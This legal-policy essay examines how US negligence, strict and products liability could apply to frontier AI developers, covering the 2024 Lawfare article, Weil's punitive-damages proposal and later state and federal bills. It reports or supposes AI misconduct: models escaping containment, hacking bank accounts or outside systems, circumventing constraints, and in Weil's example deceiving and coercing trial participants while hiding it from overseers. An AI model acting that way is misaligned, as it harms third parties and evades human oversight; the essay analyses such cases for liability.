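# Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung on Tort Law for Frontier AI Developers

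## How the 2024 article applied negligence law to AI developers

Tort law lets people who have suffered wrongful harm sue for compensation. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges have built most of it case by case. Legislatures can change it by statute, but it applies to new technologies even before anyone passes a law about them.

On 24 May 2024, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung published *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* in Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security. Van der Merwe and Anderljung were at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research non-profit in Oxford, and Ramakrishnan taught at Yale Law School. The article discussed frontier AI developers, the few companies that build and release the most capable general-purpose AI models, and gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples.

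Frontier AI developers faced little regulation in the United States, and nobody could say whether or when Congress would change that. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung asked what tort law could do in the meantime, and what use it would still have after Congress acted. They relied mostly on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A company that is careless in developing, storing or releasing a model, they argued, may already be liable if the model injures people or damages property. Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey set out the same doctrine at greater length in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a 65-page primer for the research organisation RAND, and also concluded that developers' exposure to liability is considerable.

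### What a plaintiff has to prove

A negligence claim has five parts, and a plaintiff who fails on any of them loses.

A plaintiff must first show that the developer owed a duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others in certain ways. This is usually easy for bodily injury and property damage, because courts hold everyone to a general duty that does not depend on a contract. A developer owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who have never used its model. The duty is much narrower for emotional injury and purely financial loss.

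The next element is breach, meaning conduct that falls short of reasonable care. After that comes causation, which requires that the harm probably would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Suppose a developer skipped a test, and its model later did some damage. If the model would have passed the test and done the same damage anyway, skipping the test did not cause the harm.

The harm must also have been foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have anticipated the type of harm, though not every detail of how it came about. Lawyers usually discuss this as "proximate cause". Finally, there must be damage of a kind that courts compensate.

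Causation may well be the hardest of these for AI. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, observed that legal scholars have largely avoided it because it is difficult to tell whether an accident involved AI or was caused by it.

### How courts judge breach

Reasonable care is an objective test. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from 1837, a man ignored his neighbours' repeated warnings that his hayrick might catch fire. He lost in court after it burned, even though he had believed it was safe. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) treats the case as an early example of judges measuring a defendant against common practice. A developer's sincere confidence in its own model would not be a defence either.

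How much care is reasonable? The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known answer in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so P is really the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. An isolated test network would cost a developer $2 million and would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.1%. The reduction is 0.9 percentage points, worth $9 million in expected losses, so a company that does without the network is negligent. At a cost of $12 million it would not be. Juries seldom do this arithmetic explicitly, and for frontier AI nobody has a good value for P, since many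 of the accidents in question have never happened.

In practice, courts rely on other evidence. If the defendant broke a statute designed to prevent this sort of harm, the court will often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive proof of breach. Courts also give heavy weight to a failure to follow the industry's safety standards and customs. Expert witnesses explain what those customs are and what a careful company could have done. The RAND primer lists the practices that a plaintiff's lawyer would presumably ask about: testing models for dangerous capabilities, training them to limit unsafe behaviour, monitoring how customers use them, installing safeguards against misuse, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy).

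Following industry custom does not by itself clear a company of negligence. The leading authority is another Hand opinion, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing barges of coal from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio sets on which to hear the storm warnings. Only one towing line supplied radios to its tugs, and the others left the matter to their crews. Hand still ruled against the tugs' owners. A suitable set was cheap and fairly reliable, and he wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". An AI company that skips an affordable safeguard therefore cannot defend itself just by showing that its competitors skipped it too.

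Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung expected AI safety standards to carry quite a lot of weight. Hurwitz and Lu, who surveyed reported court decisions on technology, are more cautious. They found that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive, and that non-compliance is rarely enough by itself. They also describe AI as still in a "pre-standard" phase, in which official frameworks are multiplying faster than settled engineering practice. They expect AI standards to reach juries mainly as material for expert witnesses.

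In the litigation over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the judge allowed Tesla to cite an engineering standard to show that its system required constant supervision by the driver, but the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

### The three hypothetical cases

Van der Merwe and colleagues described three accidents and thought it plausible that the developer would be liable in each. They did not go through the elements of negligence one by one. The three negligence claims differ considerably in strength.

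In the article's "careless development" case, researchers assessing a new model prompt it to create a sophisticated computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worm escapes through a weakness in the company's containment and spreads to millions of computers, causing significant property damage. The owners would have a good negligence claim. The general duty of care covers property damage. The company can hardly call the worm unforeseeable, since its researchers asked for it and containment is meant to prevent escapes. No outside criminal intervened between the company's carelessness and the harm.

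Breach is less certain, because perhaps no reasonable inspection would have found the weakness. Someone also has to trace the worm back to the laboratory. The owner of a ruined machine has a straightforward claim, but the limits on recovery for financial loss may apply to a business that only lost a day's trade. The scenario no longer seems far-fetched, since in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database, an incident that Ramakrishnan mentions in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

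The negligence claim is much weaker in the bank case. Some months after a company releases a model, a user tells it to do something apparently harmless, such as make money. It does so by hacking into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. The victims have lost money but suffered no injury or property damage, and courts recognise a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances (the "economic-loss rule"). The 2024 article does not discuss this rule, but Ramakrishnan does in 2026. He writes that if a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a consumer, the developer is not liable under existing negligence doctrine, and that the rule might complicate recovery when a hacker steals a customer's funds from a bank. On his later account, the claim could therefore fail on duty, the first element of negligence, unless judges extend the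 law.

If the court does find a duty, the next question is whether the hacking was foreseeable. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung said only that it was "at least arguably" so. That wording was sensible in 2024 but looks too cautious now. Ramakrishnan quotes a May 2026 report by the evaluation group METR, in which AI companies described models circumventing constraints and taking "reckless excessive measures" to finish a difficult task. A developer that has seen such behaviour in its own models will struggle to argue that it was unexpected.

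The plaintiff would still need to identify what the developer should have done differently and show that it would have prevented the theft. Courts have sometimes been lenient about such proof. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that some acts are negligent because they make a certain kind of accident more likely. If that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. A plaintiff could argue on that basis that the developer failed to test for reckless behaviour and that reckless behaviour followed. Ramakrishnan considers Calabresi's version especially favourable to plaintiffs but finds milder forms of the same leniency throughout negligence law.

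In the intentional misuse case, a company releases a powerful system without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months a bad actor uses it to develop a worm that does millions of dollars of property damage. Negligence law recognises this kind of damage, and breach looks easy to prove if other developers were taking the precautions this one skipped.

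Causation also looks easy to prove, but only because Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung stipulate that the bad actor could not have made or used the worm without the system, or if the system had had decent safeguards. A real defendant would reply that the attacker could have used a rival's model or got around the safeguards. A plaintiff who won that argument would still have to explain why the developer should pay for a crime that somebody else chose to commit.

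### Misuse by third parties

An intervening cause is an event that comes after the defendant's conduct and contributes to the harm. Some intervening causes end the defendant's liability. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is that misuse by a third party ends liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it.

Under a more specific rule in the second *Restatement of Torts*, a crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was negligent because that crime was likely. The *Restatement* is a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose work courts often follow. Without this rule, nobody could be liable for failing to lock up something dangerous. The rule fits the misuse case well, since the company's fault was failing to guard against the misuse that occurred.

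Developers have made it hard to deny that misuse was foreseeable. Experts in industry and academia have warned of serious misuse for years, and many frontier companies acknowledge the danger. A company that tests whether its model can help hackers has clearly considered that hackers might use it. In 2023 a group of frontier companies promised the White House that they would test their systems for misuse, including whether the systems might make weapons easier to develop.

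The RAND primer points out that many of these risks are new in kind and have not yet materialised, which may help defendants argue that the harm was not foreseeable. It also reports that some courts hold a defendant liable only for misbehaviour that was readily or especially foreseeable.

The bigger problem is that foreseeability is only partly a question of fact. Judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it unfair to make the defendant pay. They can also accept that the misuse was foreseeable and still rule that the defendant had no duty to prevent it. Ramakrishnan cites rulings that car dealers need not find out whether their customers have valid driving licences, although it is somewhat foreseeable that some buyers will drive badly. But Ramakrishnan also cites a 2008 Florida Supreme Court ruling that anyone who possesses anthrax has a duty to guard against a criminal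 stealing and using it.

A frontier model resembles a car in that millions of people use it for ordinary work, and anthrax in that a few may be able to use it for something terrible. Anthrax seems the closer comparison when a thief steals a dangerous model's weights from a company's servers. Releasing a model to the public looks more like selling cars, and a judge who sees it that way could dismiss a negligence case before a jury considers whether the developer was careful.

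The article compared AI developers with gun manufacturers. Some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for enabling misuse, even when that misuse was foreseeable, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society or too hard for judges to administer. New York's highest court, for example, ruled in 2001 that handgun makers owed no duty of care, in their marketing and distribution, to the victims of shootings with illegally obtained guns. Other courts have been more receptive to claims against manufacturers. In 2019 Connecticut's supreme court let families of the Sandy Hook school victims sue a rifle's manufacturer over its advertising.

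The parallel is inexact, because Congress gave the gun industry broad protection from lawsuits in 2005 and the Connecticut case went ahead under an exception. No similar federal statute protected AI developers when the article appeared. But the prediction does not require a close parallel. Each state has its own tort law, and liability depends largely on what judges consider good policy, so it would be surprising if all fifty state court systems agreed on whether a developer is liable for a given worm.

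If a judge lets a misuse claim proceed, a jury decides whether the developer took adequate care. Few cases are likely to reach a jury. The RAND primer notes that the cost and risk of a trial often make it rational for a developer or its insurer to settle.

### Two stricter routes

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm they cause even if they took all reasonable care, so a plaintiff would not have to prove carelessness. Van der Merwe and colleagues considered two ways strict liability might apply to AI developers, and thought both uncertain.

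One rule covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals. Courts look at how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, and how common and valuable to society the activity is. The rule could "conceivably" apply to frontier AI development, because only a few firms develop frontier models and the risks could become unusually large if, say, the models could carry out cyberattacks on their own.

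The authors gave two reasons for doubt. Courts are reluctant to add to the list of such activities. They also generally refuse to apply the rule to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its hands. Ramakrishnan has since added another obstacle. Under the American Law Institute's third *Restatement*, an activity in common usage can never qualify, and he expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many more developers. Of the three hypothetical cases, the escaped worm looks like the best candidate, because the company still had control of the model when things went wrong. (Some scholars, among them the law professor Gabriel Weil, want strict liability for advanced AI whatever the present doctrine.)

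The other route is products liability, the special rules for harm from defective products. These rules are only partly strict, despite their reputation, and they vary from state to state. A manufacturer is strictly liable when a production flaw makes an item differ from its design. For claims about the design itself, many courts weigh its risks against its usefulness, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was negligent. Others ask whether the product was as safe as consumers would expect, which can be stricter. Claims about inadequate warnings also resemble negligence claims.

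Products liability applies only if an AI model is a product. In 2024, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung found little case law on whether software is a product, and the most common answer was that it is not, unless it is part of a physical object. They still considered products liability a significant risk for developers, because courts in at least some states might decide otherwise.

No state's courts have clearly settled the question since, as Ramakrishnan notes in 2026, though several of the rulings he cites lean towards treating software as a product. The closest to a state precedent is a 2025 Missouri Court of Appeals decision that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product, but this was an intermediate court's ruling on one app, and the case did not involve an AI model. In 2023 two courts in California disagreed about social media platforms. A federal judge treated certain design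 features as products, while a state judge held that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims go forward. A federal trial court in Florida treated an AI chatbot as a product in an early ruling in one of the first chatbot lawsuits, but federal judges cannot settle state law.

Even if the answer were clearly yes, products liability would still cover only products that a company has sold or otherwise distributed, usually commercially. It would not cover the worm that escapes during testing or a model that a thief steals from storage, so the victims would have to sue for negligence instead.

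In October 2024, the American Law Institute's council approved a project on *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* to derive principles for courts from existing tort doctrine. Ramakrishnan is one of the scholars leading the drafting.

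## Why the authors ranked liability below regulation, and what legislatures have done since

Van der Merwe and colleagues thought developers already faced negligence claims, but they did not want the United States to rely on such claims. They gave tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary" role. They wanted liability to serve as a stopgap until meaningful regulation of frontier AI exists, preferably with some help from legislatures, and to stay in place alongside robust regulation once that exists. If the country could have only one of the two, they wrote, it should "probably" choose regulation.

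Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung described three ways to make developers take care. A government can require certain safety practices in advance. It can fine a company that ignores the requirement, or prosecute in egregious cases. After harm has occurred, courts can make the company pay damages. Tort law supplies only the damages, so it does nothing directly about a reckless developer that hasn't yet caused harm.

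### Why keep liability under regulation

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung gave four reasons for keeping liability even under a good regulator, one of which is that tort law adapts case by case. A regulator has to anticipate a danger, write a rule and keep revising it as the technology changes, usually knowing less about the models than the companies do. A court only has to decide, once the facts are known, whether one developer took reasonable care on one occasion. The law professor Paul Ohm made a similar point at a Senate hearing in September 2026, calling the common law "flexible and adaptable", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

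One can hold this view and still complain, as the authors do, that tort doctrine develops slowly. Reasonable care in 2026 means whatever a careful company would do in 2026, so the standard can rise without anyone amending the law. But a developer may not learn from a court until 2031 what it should have done in 2026.

They also thought industry would find it harder to capture the tort system, since lobbying one agency is easier than influencing many courts in fifty states. They admitted that companies can still lobby legislatures for "tort reform", but that seems to understate the problem, because Congress can override every state at once, as it largely did for gun manufacturers in 2005. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI rules, which the Senate struck out by 99 votes to 1.

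Liability also makes it more expensive to break the rules. To use invented numbers, suppose a safety rule costs $20 million to follow, the fine for breaking it is $1 million, and the regulator catches half of all violations. A company that cares only about money will break the rule and expect to pay $500,000. If breaking the rule also adds one percentage point to the chance of a $5 billion accident for which victims could recover in full, the company can expect another $50 million in damages, so complying is cheaper. Plaintiffs' lawyers can also demand internal documents, which may reveal violations that the regulator missed. But liability adds this incentive only for rules that prevent accidents. If a developer fails to publish a report on time, victims of a later accident will struggle to show that this failure caused their injuries.

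The remaining reason is that liability can reward care beyond what regulation requires. A company that meets every regulation but ignores a safety practice common among its competitors may well lose in court. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that negligence only pushes companies to adopt well-established practices. That is a little too strong, because the tugboat owners in *The T.J. Hooper* lost for lacking radios that most of their competitors also lacked. But those radios were already on sale, and negligence law gives a company much less reason to invent a safety method than to adopt an existing one.

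### Compliance as evidence

A developer that follows every regulation can still lose a negligence case. Unless a legislature has specified otherwise, courts typically treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. Regulations usually set a minimum, and a company may know about a danger that the regulator missed. For example, a model might pass a required test for hacking ability, and the developer's staff might then discover a serious flaw that the test does not cover. Releasing the model anyway would comply with the rule but might still be negligent.

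Compliance remains useful evidence for the defence, and van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung thought this partly answered the complaint that regulation and liability together would overburden developers. Legislatures can go further and make compliance a partial or complete defence. The policy researcher Dean Ball points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that many states have done so for products that meet federal standards.

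### Where lawsuits fail

If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose model it was. Even a victim who does know may face a long chain of companies. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. He expects a victim would sue Anthropic because it is the easiest target, even if it bore little blame.

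Weil is more optimistic about tracing harm. Nobody can link a particular climate disaster to a particular tonne of carbon dioxide, but AI accidents are likely to be more concentrated and easier to link to a specific system. This is a fair argument for preferring liability to a tax on AI risk, but a weaker one against regulation, since inspectors do not have to trace harm.

Some harms also have no obvious plaintiff. Election interference and a degraded information environment rarely cause the injuries or property damage that courts compensate, as Weil concedes. In an example he adds, Meta releases a model's weights, Chinese laboratories learn from them, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and its hastily built system hurts someone. No court would hold Meta liable. Harm can also be spread too thinly for people to sue. If ten million people lose $5 each, the total is $50 million, but hardly anyone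 will hire a lawyer to recover $5.

Years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment. Most viable claims settle, which leaves no precedent for the next case. (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung noted that the prospect of long litigation may make companies more careful.) Weil's solution is for legislatures to set the liability rules early, because companies respond to the liability they expect. That would work, but like regulation, it requires legislatures to act.

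Judges and juries may also lack the expertise to decide whether a developer was careful. They can hear expert witnesses, but many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies. Weil replies that courts handle technical evidence all the time, and that a jury knows more than a regulator did because it has seen how the system failed. He does not address the experts' independence. However, AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) raises similar doubts about whether state attorneys general have the expertise, so this seems one of the weaker reasons for preferring regulation.

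Two other worries became central to the dispute with Weil: that some catastrophes would cost more than any developer could pay, and that liability might discourage useful innovation.

The best argument for ranking liability below regulation is that a lawsuit needs an injured person who can identify the culprit, while a regulator can act without one. But the United States has no competent regulator to compare with its existing courts.

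### The winner's curse

Liability deters a company only to the extent that the company thinks its model is dangerous. The authors worried about a "winner's curse", a term from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. With AI, the company that releases a model may be the one that most underestimated its risk.

Suppose five companies have equally capable models. Releasing any one of them carries a 2% chance of an accident that would cost its developer $10 billion in damages, so the expected cost is $200 million. Each company would earn only $120 million from a release, so none of them should go ahead. But the companies don't know the true risk. They estimate it at 3%, 2.5%, 2%, 1.5% and 1%, and their average is correct. The company that estimated 1% expects to pay $100 million in damages and make a $20 million profit, so it releases its model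 even though the other four hold back.

The more companies there are, the more likely it is that one will release. If each has an independent 10% chance of underestimating the risk badly enough to do so, the chance that at least one releases is 41% with five companies and 65% with ten. Higher damages would help. If damages were $20 billion, even the optimistic company would expect to pay $200 million and would hold back, though a still more optimistic one might not.

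Van der Merwe and colleagues concluded that regulators should require certain precautions from every company developing sufficiently powerful models, however risky the company thinks its models are. Weil would instead require insurance, so that a more cautious underwriter also has to judge the model. Insurers can also suffer from a winner's curse, since the one with the lowest estimate of the risk will offer the cheapest policy. Experienced insurers adjust their prices for this, but they have very few past claims to go on for frontier AI.

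### Writing duties into statute

The article suggested that legislatures spell out what reasonable care involves. Statutes might explicitly require the testing, safeguards and security that a plaintiff's lawyer would already ask about, and add a duty to deliberate about the risks before major decisions.

California came close to doing some of this with SB 1047. An early version covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Weil (2024) explains in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* that developers of potentially hazardous models would have needed a "kill switch" and a safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harms, such as cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. In August 2024 legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take reasonable care. The quality of a developer's safety plan, including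 how it compared with other developers' plans, would have been relevant to whether the developer had met that duty, but not conclusive.

Negligence law already required reasonable care. The bill's main additions would have been to let the state's attorney general sue and to extend the duty to models that "materially" enable someone else to cause a critical harm. Courts are least predictable in cases of misuse by third parties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security.

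Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 contains no general duty of reasonable care, but it may help plaintiffs indirectly, because the published plans show what each company promised to do and what its competitors were doing.

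New York also ended up with a narrower law than its legislature first passed. The legislature's 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the act close to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

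California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, deals with liability directly but is narrow. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The developer in the bank-hacking case could not use that defense, but it could still contest foreseeability and causation, and AB 316 does not create a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. Rhode Island's S0358 would have gone much further by making developers pay for certain injuries to non-users even if they had taken considerable care, but the legislature did not pass it in 2025.

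### Compulsory insurance and the Price-Anderson Act

An insurer can charge a careless developer more, and the developer feels a higher premium immediately, while a lawsuit is distant and speculative. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung therefore thought compulsory insurance worth studying, but they noted that insurers may monitor their customers less than people suppose, usually insist on a cap, and may be unable to price unprecedented catastrophes.

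Weil wanted the required insurance cover to rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. Under his proposal, a developer that could neither buy a policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy the model. This could amount to a ban if insurers refused to sell. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability made it hard for vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers, day-care providers and others to afford insurance or even find it. None of SB 53, the RAISE Act and AB 316 requires developers to carry liability insurance.

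The obvious precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the liability of nuclear power companies and requires them to insure up to the limit. Society bears most of the cost above it. The 2024 article mentions the act in one sentence, as an example of a statute that changed the common law, and does not recommend a cap on developers' liability. Weil nonetheless took it to suggest that the act might be a good model for AI, and objected that developers should bear the risk of catastrophe themselves, directly or through insurers. Ball came closer to the position Weil criticized in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, which suggested that collective insurance like the nuclear industry's might eventually suit catastrophic AI risks.

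### Liability shields

A liability shield protects companies from suits, either outright or only if they meet set standards. The best-known outright shield is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. The article opposed a shield that broad for frontier AI. It was more open to conditional shields but warned that companies would have less reason to exceed the required standards, and that safety practices might stop improving while the field was still young.

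Ball proposed a conditional shield in April 2025. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join. Those that earned a certificate would be immune from tort suits over other people's misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every company it had certified would lose its immunity.

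His main argument is that AI is a platform technology like electricity or the telephone. He says that fraud victims cannot sue the phone company, and that because people use intelligence in everything they do, almost any misuse of it is foreseeable. He also fears that one bad ruling could set back the whole American industry.

In the hypothetical cases from 2024, Ball's shield would leave the developer liable for the worm that escaped during testing but not for the worm that a criminal made. The criminal's victims could sue only the criminal, who may be untraceable or penniless, even if the developer had been negligent in the ordinary sense. Ball's exceptions cover the worst conduct, and competition between private bodies might keep standards improving. But the authors' worry remains, because a certified company still gains no further legal protection by doing more than its certificate requires.

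California's SB 813 would have shielded developers that met third-party standards, but the legislature did not pass it in 2025. Congress has not passed the RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill that would protect developers from some suits over professionals' use of AI if the developers published technical documentation.

### Congress

The Trump administration has reversed the article's ranking. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue existing liability law would work better than new rules. She also found few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes damage, or on how careful its developer must be, so current case law is a poor basis for using liability instead of regulation.

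Some members of Congress want to make it easier to sue AI developers. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, settling a question that state courts have left open, and would create a federal products liability claim. Congress has not passed it.

Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill on civil and criminal liability after several AI models hacked outside systems in 2026. Hawley planned to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so this would add little where negligence law already covers the damage. It could matter more for financial losses, as in one of Hawley's examples, where an AI system shuts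 down a bank and customers cannot get their money.

In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

Other proposals are mainly regulatory. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with requirements varying by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Senators have also discussed a "duty of care". Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a power for the commerce secretary to request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This is not quite a duty of care in the tort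 sense, because it would not necessarily give victims a right to sue.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that outside evaluators would assess developers but would not need a licence. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The model would have to pose an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

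Like the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted none of these proposals.

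The wording of a federal statute that overrides state law can determine whether tort claims survive. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a statute overriding state "requirements" for medical devices applied to judge-made duties as well as state legislation, so a patient injured by a federally approved catheter lost his negligence claim. A loosely worded AI statute could likewise block claims against developers.

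## The dispute with Gabriel Weil over strict liability and catastrophe

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so a $500 billion accident would cost a developer with $5 billion in assets no more than a $5 billion accident would. Van der Merwe and colleagues concluded in 2024 that damages cannot give a company a financial reason to take proper care against harms it could not pay for. Judges can weaken deterrence further, because they sometimes limit liability for very large harms on the ground that "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability is unfair.

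Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung also feared that liability, especially strict liability, would discourage useful innovation. A new model may benefit many people who never pay its developer. If the developer has to pay for all the harm but collects only some of the benefit, it may hold back a model that would have done more good than harm. They thought strict liability might still suit cases where carelessness is hard to judge or prove, and they wanted more research on the right mix.

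Weil answered in August 2024 that liability should be the centrepiece of AI governance. In his view, the basic problem is that developers create risks that other people bear, which economists call a negative externality. Liability tackles this directly by making developers pay, and it does not require a government agency to know how to make a model safe. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he explained that if a developer sees a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, he wants it to wait six months for better safety tools.

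Weil agrees that existing tort law does too little about very large harms. He had already argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review under a new title) that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. So the dispute is about whether courts or legislatures can change tort law enough. Weil proposes strict liability, compulsory insurance and a new use of punitive damages. He was due to defend all three in a February 2026 talk, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

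### Punitive damages for near misses

Punitive damages are money that a court awards beyond compensation, normally to punish and deter. Weil would use them to charge a developer for a catastrophe that could have happened but did not. After a real catastrophe the developer would be bankrupt, or there might be no courts left, so courts have to award the damages earlier, after a small accident that reveals the same danger.

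Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human overseers. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, which makes $10 million in compensatory damages. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

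0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

The size of the award depends on the 0.2% estimate. A jury that believed 0.02% would award $200 million, and one that believed 2% would award $20 billion. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil suggests that evaluators examine specific routes to catastrophe and estimate, for each, how likely the model is to be capable of it and how likely a capable model would be to take it. He expects juries to be inaccurate but thinks this matters little unless they err consistently in one direction. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested limiting juries' discretion with a fixed formula based on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone, but Weil finds the formula too arbitrary.

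He also points out that regulators have to estimate the risk too. That is true, but they can often use a rougher estimate. A $10 million test that would halve the risk of a trillion-dollar catastrophe is worth requiring whether the risk is 0.02% or 2%.

The $2 billion also ignores how likely the near miss was. Weil's formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages is

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected catastrophic harm, CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. The last fraction measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, compared with precautions against the average injury. If that fraction is 1 and CT is $10 million, each trial participant gets $2 billion × 1/100, or $20 million.

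But suppose that, before deployment, there was only a 10% chance of the trial going wrong in this way. The expected compensable harm was then $1 million, and the formula gives $200 million per participant, or $20 billion in all. This is the right amount for deterrence, since a 10% chance of paying $20 billion costs the developer $2 billion on average. However, Weil defines CT as expected harm but then describes estimating it as working out how much harm the system has actually done. If CT is actual harm, the total award stays at $2 billion, and the developer pays only $200 million on average for a $2 billion risk. The award in his clinical trial example falls short in the same way unless the accident was certain to happen.

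A larger award fixes the incentive but is harder to collect. If the chance of a near miss were 1%, the award would be $200 billion, which would bankrupt most developers and bring back the original problem of damages they can't pay. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, so insurance would cover little of the award.

Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness, and a developer that sincerely thought its system was safe has probably shown neither. Weil does not expect courts to drop this requirement. The law and economics scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a defendant escapes liability, and courts did not follow them. Recklessness may be easier to prove when the developer knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan writes that a developer would invite punitive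 damages if it defended a dangerous release by arguing that it could not reduce the risk.

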